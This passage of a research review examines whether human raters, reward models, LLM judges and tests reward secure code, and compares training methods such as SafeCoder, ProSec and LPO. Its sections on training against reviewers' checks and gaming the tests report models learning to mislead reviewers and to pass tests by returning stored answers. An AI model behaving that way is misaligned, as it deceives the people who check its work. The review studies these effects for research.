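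In practice, a model can produce far more than two texts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token and never compares whole texts, so it can write the secure version even when the insecure one has a higher total probability, contrary to what Melo and colleagues argue. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to a token that starts a bounds check and 40% to one that carries on without it. The check takes 20 more tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, because the model could also word the condition or the error message differently. The exact text of the fix then has a probability of $0.6 \times 0.8^{20}$, or 0.7%, so the flawed text is about 58 times more likely. Yet greedy decoding adds the check every time, and random sampling adds some version of it 60% of the time. The odds formula requires the combined probability of all the secure answers, which a comparison between two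 exact texts doesn't give.

Sometimes the options at such a branching point are almost equally likely. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made tiny changes to prompts and had three open models complete them with greedy decoding. In one case, a typo changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder-33B omit a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its target folder.

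### How often models actually write the flaw

Measuring how often models write flawed code comes closer to the quantity in the formula. These rates are much lower than 84%, the share of pairs in which the flawed text has the higher total probability. On ordinary coding tasks, four base models in *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) each produced vulnerable code in 3.6% to 4.7% of 700 completions. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) reports a rate of 12.8% for CodeLlama-7B on a security benchmark, counting only the flaw that each task targeted. Copilot's 40% came from tasks that invited flaws. The starting share of insecure answers thus varies at least tenfold with the request, and 90% is realistic only for particular patterns.

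In the three tasks where Copilot had to handle a pointer that might be null (pointing to nothing), 58 of 66 programs were vulnerable, mostly because they lacked a check. Comparing total probabilities would not predict this result. For CodeLlama-13B, null-pointer flaws had the smallest average preference loss (roughly, how much lower the fix's log-probability is than the flawed code's) of the 12 most common types, at 30, compared with 68 for SQL injection. The contrast is only suggestive because the models differ, but the loss may be low because a null check is usually a short addition.

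Code length affects security as well as complicating its measurement, because when a fix needs extra lines, the model can leave them out. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) tested models on repairing flawed code and found them most reliable where a single standard replacement exists, as with parameterised queries, and least reliable where they had to add a check that the original code lacked, for example on a file path. A reward may therefore more easily train a model to swap one query for another than to add checks it tends to skip.

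### From base models to tuned ones

Base-model probabilities cannot show what a tuned model will do. In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 widely used models pairs of functions from before and after real security fixes and asked which version they preferred, without mentioning security. On C and C++ code, the models chose the fix between 48% and 88% of the time, and 76% on average. Asking for the more secure version added only about two percentage points. The gap between these results and the 16% for base models may not be due to tuning, because most of these models are newer and choosing between two finished functions is easier than writing one. A preference for longer, more careful-looking code would also raise the score, since fixes tend to be longer.

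Comparing a base model with its own tuned version is more informative. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) includes this comparison for Qwen3-8B. Models judged the flawed and fixed versions of each function separately. The net score is the share of pairs a model got right minus the share it got exactly backwards, so guessing gives zero. The base version scored −0.02 and the tuned version 0.12, so general tuning came with a modest ability to report the difference between flawed and fixed code. Tuning aimed at security did not reliably help, as seven models with such training scored between −0.03 and 0.04.

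## What people, reward models and tests reward in code

Researchers can estimate the reward gap by giving a grader, such as a reward model, a developer or a test suite, a secure and an insecure program for the same request and checking which scores higher. The better general-purpose reward models score the secure version higher in about three out of four pairs. Developers mostly see no difference between the two. Both versions pass the tests unless the flaw also makes the program fail on a tested input.

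### Developers comparing two programs

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test on people. Three developers judged each pair of programs on one stated quality, drawn from a group of 18 who nearly all had more than two years of programming experience. For the security pairs, the researchers took Python code in which static analysers had found a vulnerability, used GPT-4o to repair each snippet, and ran the analysers again to confirm the repair, which left 207 pairs. The majority vote picked the correct program in 84.9% of pairs and the faster one in 74.9%, but the more secure one in only 59.7%. Guessing would give 50%.

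A tie counted as half a point, so the low figure doesn't mean that developers liked insecure code. The published margins show how many ties there were.

| Quality judged | Right | Tie | Wrong | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 1.73 |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 1.09 |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 0.39 |

When the developers did prefer one version on security, they were right about 87% of the time. They just seldom preferred one.

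The last column translates votes into scores. Reward models trained on pairs usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference is the logarithm of the odds, so a 59.7% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.39. With β at 0.04, that is nearly 10β, more than the 6.8β that was enough to cut an insecure pattern from 90% to 1%. This would suffice if every insecure answer lost by the same amount, but these developers had a clear preference on about a quarter of the flaws and none on the rest. If each pair stands for one kind of request, training would remove the flaws that developers noticed, leave 73.9% of the requests as they were, and reinforce the flaw in the 3.4% where developers chose wrongly. The overall insecure share would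 fall from 90% to about 70%.

Some of the ties may have been correct, since analysers sometimes give false warnings. Otherwise, the conditions favoured the developers, who were asked explicitly about security and spent about nine minutes on each efficiency or security pair. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up in a chat window usually answers the vaguer question of which program they would rather use. Liu and colleagues also collected votes of that kind on 309 tasks, and only 145 of the tasks produced a winner without conflicting votes. Preferences this noisy can convey little about a quality that most people don't notice.

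### What users accept

An older study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), shows how people come to accept insecure code in practice. It gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students, 33 with access to an assistant built on Codex and 14 without. One task, similar to the database lookup, was to write a JavaScript function that adds a name and an age to an SQL table. The assistant often wrote a query that worked but was built by joining strings, and 36% of the people who had the assistant submitted code open to SQL injection. For the control group, the paper's text gives 7% (one person), but its results table adds up to 21% (three people). After controlling for experience and training, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on this task, and a borderline one across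 all tasks (p = 0.056).

What people copied is more relevant to rewards, because a company could easily train on accepted suggestions. Participants without security experience copied about 25% of the assistant's SQL outputs into their editors, while those with experience copied 7%. One participant, on a different task, fixed a missing import, wrote some tests, saw them pass and submitted an insecure answer. An acceptance signal would have counted that as a success. Perry and colleagues did not measure whether people would have accepted a secure suggestion just as readily, so their data show that insecure code gets rewarded, but not whether it gets rewarded more than secure code.

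People who gave insecure answers also trusted the assistant more. On a task about restricting access to one folder, they rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among people who gave secure answers. Only about four people gave secure answers on that task, and the causation may run either way, since a person who distrusts the assistant will edit its code more. People had substantially changed the assistant's output in 87% of the secure answers.

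Other evidence from the period points to a smaller effect. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programmers writing C with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs than a control group. The results of Perry's one C task were inconclusive. All these results concern assistants far weaker than today's, though the people who rate the code have presumably changed less than the models.

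### What happens when training aims at a reviewer's checks

A reward also changes the answers that reviewers see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with competition-style programming problems. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for code, so they first observed their reviewers, who mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. They therefore rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

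Ten students then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on their own inputs. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs the model wrote after the training, although the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 29.6% of the old programs and 47.9% of the new ones. They spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the higher approval rate did not come from less effort.

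The new programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so reviewers found them harder to read and relied on their own tests instead. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite but failed the first test a reviewer wrote. The trained model's program passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full suite. Training on a reward that tracked human judgement quite well made the code less readable without making it more correct. The experiment did not look at security, but someone who checks a program with two or three simple inputs will rarely try a malicious one.

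Liu and colleagues estimate that three developers' votes cost $6.10 per pair, even at California's minimum wage, so developers of models and benchmarks often use a model as the judge. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes one such system, AutoCodeArena. It runs each model's program in a sandbox, and a strong language model compares the output with that of a fixed baseline system on 600 representative prompts.

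### Reward models lean towards the fixed version

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) provides the broadest measurement of what these automatic graders favour. Its benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages, grouped by which quality the two versions differ in. Roughly 990 pairs concern security, and most of those come from GitHub commits that fixed a vulnerability. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better version higher.

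| Existing reward model | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 78% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 89% | 73% |
| CodeScaler-8B (for code) | 87% | 73% |
| AceMath-72B-RM (for mathematics) | 85% | 56% |
| AceCodeRM-32B (for code) | 74% | 50% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that current reward models are largely unusable for scoring efficiency and security. That is fair for the last two rows, which are close to chance. It seems too harsh for the first four if the question is only whether ordinary rewards tend to favour secure code, because a grader that prefers the fix in three out of four pairs does favour it.

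The best evidence for the optimistic view is a control experiment by Paul and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model only on pairs that differ in correctness, yet it scored the more secure version higher in 76% of security pairs. They suggest this is because improvements in other qualities often come in the same commits as functional changes, so a model that learns to recognise one also learns something about the other. Training on all five qualities raised the figure to 93%.

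Other measurements are similar, including the 76% that Damie and colleagues found for C and C++ code. Liu and colleagues trained two small models as judges and then removed the instruction that named the quality to compare. The models' accuracy on security pairs fell from 95% to 83% for one and from 92% to 74% for the other, but both stayed well above chance.

This agreement is encouraging, but in all these tests the grader may just favour longer, more thorough-looking code. In Liu's pairs, GPT-4o also wrote every secure version, so a judge may be recognising and favouring a language model's style rather than security.

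A grader that rewards code for merely looking secure is a problem, because training pushes a model toward whatever earns a high score. Paul and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks known to fool automatic judges. Athene-RM-70B, the best of the existing models on security, picked the correct program in only 52% to 54% of these pairs, while CodeScaler-8B did so in 72% to 75%. Liu and colleagues found that judges trained on programs without comments became worse at telling correct code from incorrect code when ordinary comments were left in, possibly because a confident comment makes faulty code look sound. The judges' accuracy on security hardly changed.

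Accuracy also doesn't measure how much the scores in each pair differ. The covariance result depends on average scores, and a reward model could score the secure version slightly higher in three pairs out of four but so much lower in the fourth that the secure versions' average is no higher.

Judges that write out a grade in words have a different problem, which is probably that they often give both versions the same score. R3-Qwen3-8B got 29% of the security pairs right and LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model, got 15%. Ties would explain results that far below 50%, and Paul and colleagues observe that these judges' scores have low resolution. A tie does no harm, but under GRPO it gives the model no signal about the flaw.

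### Asking a model to look for the flaw

A developer could instead ask a general model whether each program is vulnerable. This isn't an ordinary reward, but it gives an idea of how many flaws a capable judge could notice if told to look for them. On Liu's pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the more secure version 98% of the time, and Mistral Large 2 did so 99.5% of the time. The flaws were easy to spot, however, because they had surface patterns that a static analyser had already detected, and because the judge could compare the two versions side by side.

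In reinforcement learning, the grader often sees one answer at a time. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* tested general models this way on four collections of vulnerable and safe code, with prompts that named the kind of flaw to look for. On average, 59% of the programs GPT-4.1 flagged were vulnerable (its precision), and it flagged 76% of the vulnerable programs (its recall). Gemini-2.5-Flash had a precision of 52% and a recall of 88%.

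These figures determine the reward gap if half of the programs are vulnerable, which is what one would expect of collections built from code before and after a fix. In that case precision equals recall divided by the sum of recall and the false alarm rate, so

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For GPT-4.1 the false alarm rate is 0.76 × 0.41 / 0.59, or about 52%, so it would accept 48% of secure programs and 24% of insecure ones. If acceptance earns one point, secure programs would earn 0.24 points more on average than insecure ones. For Gemini-2.5-Flash the false alarm rate is 83%, and the gap shrinks to 0.05. The table below applies the ideal formula to these gaps, with β at 0.04 and a model whose programs are initially 90% insecure.

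| Judge | Accepts secure code | Accepts insecure code | Reward gap | Insecure share after training, random errors | Insecure share after training, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 24% | 0.24 | 2% | 82% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17% | 12% | 0.05 | 70% | 86% |

As before, consistent errors do far more damage than random ones. A language model's errors are probably between the two, since it processes the same code in much the same way each time.

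The F1 score, the usual summary of a detector's performance, combines precision and recall and obscures most of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash have nearly the same F1 score (66 and 65), but GPT-4.1's reward gap is more than four times as large. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, has a much lower F1 score of 58 because it misses almost half of the flaws. But it raises so few false alarms that its reward gap is about 0.25, slightly better than GPT-4.1's. Comparing reward gaps directly is therefore a better way to choose a model to grade training answers.

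Both commercial models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Claude Mythos Preview, which found the old flaw in OpenBSD, would presumably detect more. But finding real flaws doesn't show how often a model flags safe code, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's problem is almost entirely false alarms. Cost is another obstacle. The paper on the vulnerability reward model rules out commercial models as a second grader, for functionality, because scoring every training answer with them would be too expensive.

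### Why tests pass both versions

Tests are the main source of rewards in reinforcement learning for code, and two programs that behave alike on the tested inputs get the same reward. In practice, the two database lookups behave differently only on names that contain a quotation mark. Test authors usually pick well-formed inputs that match the task description, as Paul and colleagues point out, so their tests can miss the malformed inputs an attacker would use.

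Some flaws don't affect what a function returns, so tests that check only the returned value can't catch them. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, to write the password-checking function for Django, a widely used Python framework for websites. When the password is missing or unusable, a secure version still performs a dummy check so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned the correct answer immediately, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the responses.

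Tests also limit which programs a model gets rewarded for. Automatic testing is easiest for self-contained programs such as solutions to programming contests, and Paul and colleagues note that code without outside dependencies is rare in real projects. Contest problems have no database, login page or uploaded files, so many insecure patterns can't occur in the solutions, and training rewards neither the insecure version nor a secure one. Training on contest problems can therefore change those patterns only through generalisation.

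Some insecure code fails ordinary tests. For example, a program that writes past the end of a buffer may crash on a long but legitimate input. Rewards for passing tests should discourage such flaws a little, in proportion to how often they cause visible errors.

### Working code and secure code on the same tasks

Zhao and colleagues measured how far apart the two can be. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from real Python projects, covering 79 kinds of flaw. They built each task in four steps:

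1. They found a commit that fixed a known vulnerability and also added tests for it.
2. They went back to the version before the fix and had an agent delete the feature that contained the flaw.
3. They had another agent write a request for the missing feature that didn't mention security.
4. They checked that the original flawed code passed the project's functional tests and failed the new security tests, while the fixed code passed both.

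The agents under test then had to write the feature. An average task came with about 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. These are the results for four models in SWE-agent, one of the three agent programs in the study:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 25% |
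| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 36% |

A reward based on the functional tests would have given full marks to all of Claude's working solutions, 79% of which were vulnerable. That percentage is a poor guide to ordinary code, because SusVibes includes only tasks where a human programmer wrote the flaw and the existing tests missed it. SusVibes does show that a project can have dozens of tests for a feature and still accept a known, exploitable flaw in it.

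The comparison between models is more relevant to training, but the last column of the table is slightly unfair because each model solved a different set of tasks. Zhao and colleagues therefore also looked only at tasks that all four models had solved, and averaged over the three agent programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest at writing working code, was the most secure at 30%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest, was the least secure at 18%. Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many tasks as its predecessor in SWE-agent, yet its average on the shared tasks was only 21%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that current training for reasoning improves function much more than security. The evidence is suggestive at best, partly because the shared set for SWE-agent can contain at most 34 tasks, the number Gemini 2.5 Pro solved. Gemini 3 Pro was also the more secure of the two with that program,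 and fell behind only in the other two. Google also changed far more than the reward between the two models.

Another of their experiments gives weak evidence that a test reward can work against security. They had Claude 4 Sonnet list the kinds of security flaw a task might lead to, then write the code with those in mind. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. A reward for passing functional tests would therefore have scored the security-minded attempts seven points lower on average. The difference is 13 tasks for one model, so it might not hold elsewhere, though it matches the earlier file-upload example. When the prompt named the right flaw, the working share fell less, to 55.4%, and 15.1% of solutions were both working and secure.

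All of these agents ran on 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. The functional tests would still pass the same flaws.

### Gaming the tests

A program can also earn the test reward without doing the task if the tests are predictable, by detecting their inputs and returning stored answers. Weaker signals are even easier to satisfy. Paul and colleagues mention rewards for code that compiles, which a program can earn with logic that runs only during compilation. Such rewards teach a model to satisfy the check, and a later section covers whether that habit spreads to other behaviour.

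When tests cover a quality well, rewarding programs for passing them improves that quality. In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues used two tests per problem as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same model with each problem's full suite, about 34 tests on average. This time the programs did become more correct, and the incorrect ones misled reviewers far less often. But good tests are hard to get. Developers increasingly have models write them, and according to Paul and colleagues, many of these methods decide which tests are right by checking whether generated tests and generated programs agree, which can produce brittle or plainly wrong tests. If most generated programs build their queries by joining strings, nothing in such a method favors a test that those queries would fail.

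### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Experienced maintainers notice problems that tests don't catch, and they decide whether code enters a project. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared their judgement with test results. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested agents from early 2025 on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Reviewers at METR took one random attempt per task and judged whether a project could merge it without substantial extra work. The agents often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality.

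The second, larger study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in open-source projects and the projects' own tests check the result. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three of those projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the rejection rate ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human contributors, they had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments.

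The Decoder reports that many of the rejected changes passed the tests but failed to fix the underlying problem, so the rejections were not only about style. The tests missed ordinary bugs as well as poor quality, even though these projects have better tests than most.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that tests taken from a real change are sometimes written to confirm one particular solution, so a different solution that is just as good fails. Zhao and colleagues ran into the same problem with security tests, and had people check all of them and rewrite those that depended on details of the original fix. When such strict tests determine the training reward, they penalize a model for solving the problem in an unexpected way, and a secure solution that adds its own checks is more likely to be unexpected.

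A reward based on merge decisions would probably favour better code more reliably than tests do, since maintainers look at readability and design as well as function. It would favour secure code only to the extent that maintainers notice vulnerabilities. They know their own projects much better than the developers in Liu's experiment knew the snippets they saw, which should help them spot problems. But maintainers still miss some vulnerabilities, and every task in SusVibes began with one that a real project had accepted.

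## Experiments that train on pairs of secure and insecure code

Ordinary graders overlook many flaws, but researchers can instead train models on pairs of programs written for the same request, one secure and one insecure, with the secure one labelled as better. Models trained this way write code with far fewer detectable flaws in their developers' own tests. When other researchers tested both the code's security and whether it worked, one group found that the training had done more harm than good, while another found a clear benefit.

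### How DPO learns from a pair

Take the two database lookups again, and call the parameterised one $y^+$ and the joined one $y^-$. DPO adjusts the model to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

The first fraction is the parameterised lookup's current probability divided by its probability under the starting model $\pi_0$, and the second is the same ratio for the joined lookup. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry formula. Before training, both fractions are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the parameterised lookup and halves that of the joined one, the bracket becomes log 4 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

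DPO needs no reward model because Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal policy to express the score as $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta \log Z$. As before, $Z$ cancels in the difference between two answers' scores.

If the labels always favour the secure version, the loss keeps falling as the model raises that version's probability relative to the insecure one, whatever the value of β. How much the insecure version's probability falls therefore depends on when the developers stop training.

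A bigger problem is that the loss only compares the two answers with each other. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three possible answers whose probabilities start at 30%, 20% and 50%. In training, the first is preferred to the second. A model that ends at 20%, 0% and 80% has a perfect DPO loss, even though the preferred answer has become less likely. If the third answer puts the name into the query with Python's string formatting, which allows the same injection, the insecure share has risen from 70% to 80%.

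That outcome is not typical, but Yin and colleagues did see preferred answers become less probable in real training. They tracked 500 examples for each of two tasks in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, with a larger drop for the rejected ones. The lost probability went to the answers the model already favoured, which is unhelpful if those answers are insecure.

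The choice of rejected answer also matters. *RAPO-Sol* (2026), on code for blockchain contracts, warns that the training signal may be weak if the two versions differ only in style, and that the comparison may be trivial if the rejected version is too corrupted.

### SafeCoder, the supervised baseline

He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, trained models on pairs of secure and insecure code without a preference loss. Their method, SafeCoder, uses examples from real security fixes, which are hard to find. They searched 145 million GitHub commits, and keyword filters left about 150,000. CodeQL, a static analyser, could process 25,000 of those and confirmed a fix in 1,211. After cleaning and balancing, 465 examples remained. Adding an older collection brought the training set to 1,268 pairs covering 25 CWE types in six languages.

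SafeCoder's loss covers only the tokens that differ between the two versions. If $M^+$ marks those tokens in the secure version and $M^-$ marks them in the insecure one, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t \in M^+} \log P(y^+_t) - \sum_{t \in M^-} \log\left(1 - P(y^-_t)\right)$$

The first sum trains the model by ordinary imitation, and the second penalises it for giving the insecure tokens a high probability. In one training example, the two versions differ only in the length of an RSA key, which is 2,048 bits in the secure version and 1,024 in the insecure one, so training targets only that number. The researchers mixed these pairs with a much larger set of ordinary instructions and answers so that the model also learned to follow requests.

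The SafeCoder experiments covered six pretrained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and 60 tasks, with 100 programs per task. CodeQL checked each program for the flaw its task targeted. The pretrained models wrote secure code 56% to 67% of the time, and SafeCoder raised this to between 89% and 93%. HumanEval scores after SafeCoder training were at most about three points lower than after ordinary instruction tuning.

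Ordinary instruction tuning, with no security data, also raised security by 3 to 10 points in every model. This mildly supports the idea that general improvement helps security, although the models were trained to imitate chosen answers rather than on a reward.

### ProSec

Real fixes are scarce, and they come from human programmers, whose mistakes may differ from a model's. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, instead had models produce the flaws. Their method, ProSec, works on a model that has already finished its other training:

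1. For each programming language and CWE type, Claude 3.5 Haiku lists situations in which the flaw tends to occur. It then works them into ordinary coding requests without naming the flaw. The researchers generate 10,000 requests per type and keep the 2,000 most varied.
2. The model in training answers the requests, and a static analyser picks out the flawed answers.
3. The same model receives each flawed answer with the analyser's report and repairs it. If the analyser finds nothing wrong with the repair, the two versions form a pair.
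4. For the original, ordinary requests, the researchers add pairs with the opposite lesson. These prefer the model's normal answer and reject the security repair.

In step 3, the researchers used repairs rather than any answer the analyser accepted, because an answer can pass by avoiding the dangerous operation. For instance, when asked for a program that runs a command on a folder the user names, the model may write one that always runs a fixed example command. That program is safe, but the model can't learn from it how to handle the user's input.

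The pairs in step 4 keep the model from adding security code where it doesn't belong. Before training, the model succeeded on 43% of ordinary coding tasks. With only a tenth of the pairs, the share of flawed answers fell to 6%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks fell to 15%. With 70% of the pairs, 26% of answers were flawed and the success rate was 45%. Ranking the two models by security alone would favor the one trained with fewer pairs, despite its poor performance on ordinary tasks.

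ProSec's full set had about 10,000 entries. Xu and colleagues trained on them mainly with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares responses by their average log-probability per token and does not use the starting model as a reference. On 694 requests from CyberSecEval, a security benchmark from Meta, the share of flawed code fell from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini and from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama-7B. Training the same models on SafeCoder's pairs reduced it only to 45% and 40%, respectively. DPO on ProSec's pairs did worse than SimPO, but the researchers tuned the settings thoroughly only for SimPO.

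This test favours ProSec somewhat, because the researchers chose the training pairs with the same static analyser that CyberSecEval uses. A model could score well by learning that analyser's rules. The researchers also measured ordinary coding ability on separate tasks, so the results don't show whether the more secure answers still did what the user asked.

### Localized Preference Optimization

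In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) generated their pairs with a stronger model, GPT-4o. They combined 534 descriptions of security problems with 75 Python libraries that are easy to misuse, and asked GPT-4o for a task, an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation of the difference. Analysers found problems in 37% of the supposedly secure programs. One round of corrections reduced this to 13%. Three rounds reduced it to 9%, but with three rounds GPT-4o began to over-engineer the code, and models trained on that code did slightly worse on both security and ordinary coding. The final data set, DiSCo, has 9,987 pairs covering 431 CWE types.

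Training has two stages. The model first learns by imitation to write an explanation of the likely security problem and then the secure program. The second stage, Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), compares only the tokens that differ:

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\frac{1}{|y^+|}\sum_{t \in M^+} \log \pi(y^+_t) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\sum_{t \in M^-} \log \pi(y^-_t)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha \sum_{t \notin M^+} \log \pi(y^+_t)$$

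$|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is the margin by which the secure tokens' score should exceed the insecure tokens' score. In the database example, $M^-$ covers the code that joins the name into the query, and $M^+$ covers the question mark and the separately passed name. The last sum, which has a small weight α, continues ordinary imitation training on the rest of the secure answer.

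Hasan and colleagues tested four models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters and counted any flaw that CodeQL or Bandit reported. These are the averages over the four models on SecurityEval, a set of security-related tasks, and on an ordinary coding benchmark:

| Training | Answers with a flaw | Ordinary tasks solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 34.5% |
| SafeCoder | 50.7% | 40.8% |
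| Imitation on DiSCo | 29.9% | 40.6% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 29.3% | 40.6% |
| Imitation, then SimPO | 30.3% | 40.6% |
| Imitation, then LPO | 15.7% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o's secure answers. DPO and SimPO added almost nothing further, while LPO halved the remaining flaws. But results depended heavily on the test. On tasks from Pearce and colleagues' Copilot study, 60% to 75% of answers still had a flaw after LPO.

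The researchers attribute LPO's advantage to the fact that a loss over all tokens dilutes the signal from the few that matter. This can't fully explain the problem with DPO, because tokens before the first difference have the same probability in both versions and cancel out. The problem may come from the tokens after the first difference. A model can lower the DPO loss by making the return line less probable once it has written a query by joining strings, which does nothing to stop it from joining them in the first place. A loss on only the differing tokens gives the model less opportunity to do this.

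Removing the imitation term from LPO cut StarCoder2's flawed answers further, from 11% to 8%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model solved from 39% to 27%. Hasan and colleagues report that models trained without the term tend to write incoherent code or code that doesn't parse, which an analyser can wrongly classify as secure. In the ProSec experiments, too, the model that appeared most secure was worse at coding.

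### When pairs do more than imitation

Yin and colleagues compared imitation and DPO using 3,145 pairs that they made by inserting flaws into solutions to programming-contest problems. Across six models, the average safety rate on CyberSecEval rose from 73.0% to 86.8% with imitation, but only to 74.6% with DPO. Imitation followed by DPO gave 87.0%. In their theory, imitation is enough when the example answer is verifiably as good as any other, as they think is the case for security, while pairs should help more when there may be better answers than those in the data. Their efficiency results give this some support. In five of the six models, adding DPO after imitation raised the share of working programs that ran faster than a reference solution.

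An analyser's approval doesn't prove that a program is secure, so calling security verifiable is generous. The large gain from imitation is also a little suspicious, because a model that imitates contest solutions may write simpler programs with fewer places for a flaw. The safety rate in this comparison didn't account for whether the programs worked.

Still, both this comparison and the LPO experiments suggest that plain DPO adds little to imitation. Preference training helped more in ProSec, perhaps because the rejected answers were flawed code that the model itself had written. A model trained on GPT-4o's mistakes may learn to avoid programs it would never have written.

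In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on secure programs and another on the insecure counterparts, then compared how the weights had changed. With imitation, the two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B moved in similar directions, and 96% of the weight changes had the same sign. Both copies seem to have learned mostly what the secure and insecure programs have in common. With LPO, only 21% of the changes had the same sign. Some of this difference is expected, because the LPO loss for the insecure copy is largely the reverse of the loss for the secure one. Negative examples also helped in SafeCoder, where removing the penalty on insecure tokens lowered security by 5 points in one model and by more than 10 in another.

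### Tests by other researchers

In February 2026, *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* included ProSec and SafeCoder as baselines for its own method, SecCoderX, which trains with a security grader. The researchers scored security and function on the same answers. They also calculated an effective safety rate, in which each secure answer counts only as much as its function score. Their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

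| Test | Training | Safety rate | Function score | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | None added | 61.5% | 54.3% | 32.0% |
| | ProSec | 69.3% | 25.7% | 16.1% |
| | SafeCoder | 67.9% | 39.4% | 24.3% |
| CWEval | None added | 33.6% | 60.2% | 32.9% |
| | ProSec | 27.4% | 48.6% | 25.0% |
| | SafeCoder | 19.5% | 41.3% | 16.0% |
| Average | None added | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
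| | ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| | SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |

The average safety rate hardly changed with ProSec because the score rose on CyberSecEval and fell on CWEval. Both methods improved the CyberSecEval score, but that test relies on an analyser that can approve code that doesn't work. CWEval judges security by outcomes, and nearly every secure answer from the original model also worked, which suggests that broken code rarely passes. Much of the apparent loss of security on CWEval may therefore come from code that doesn't work.

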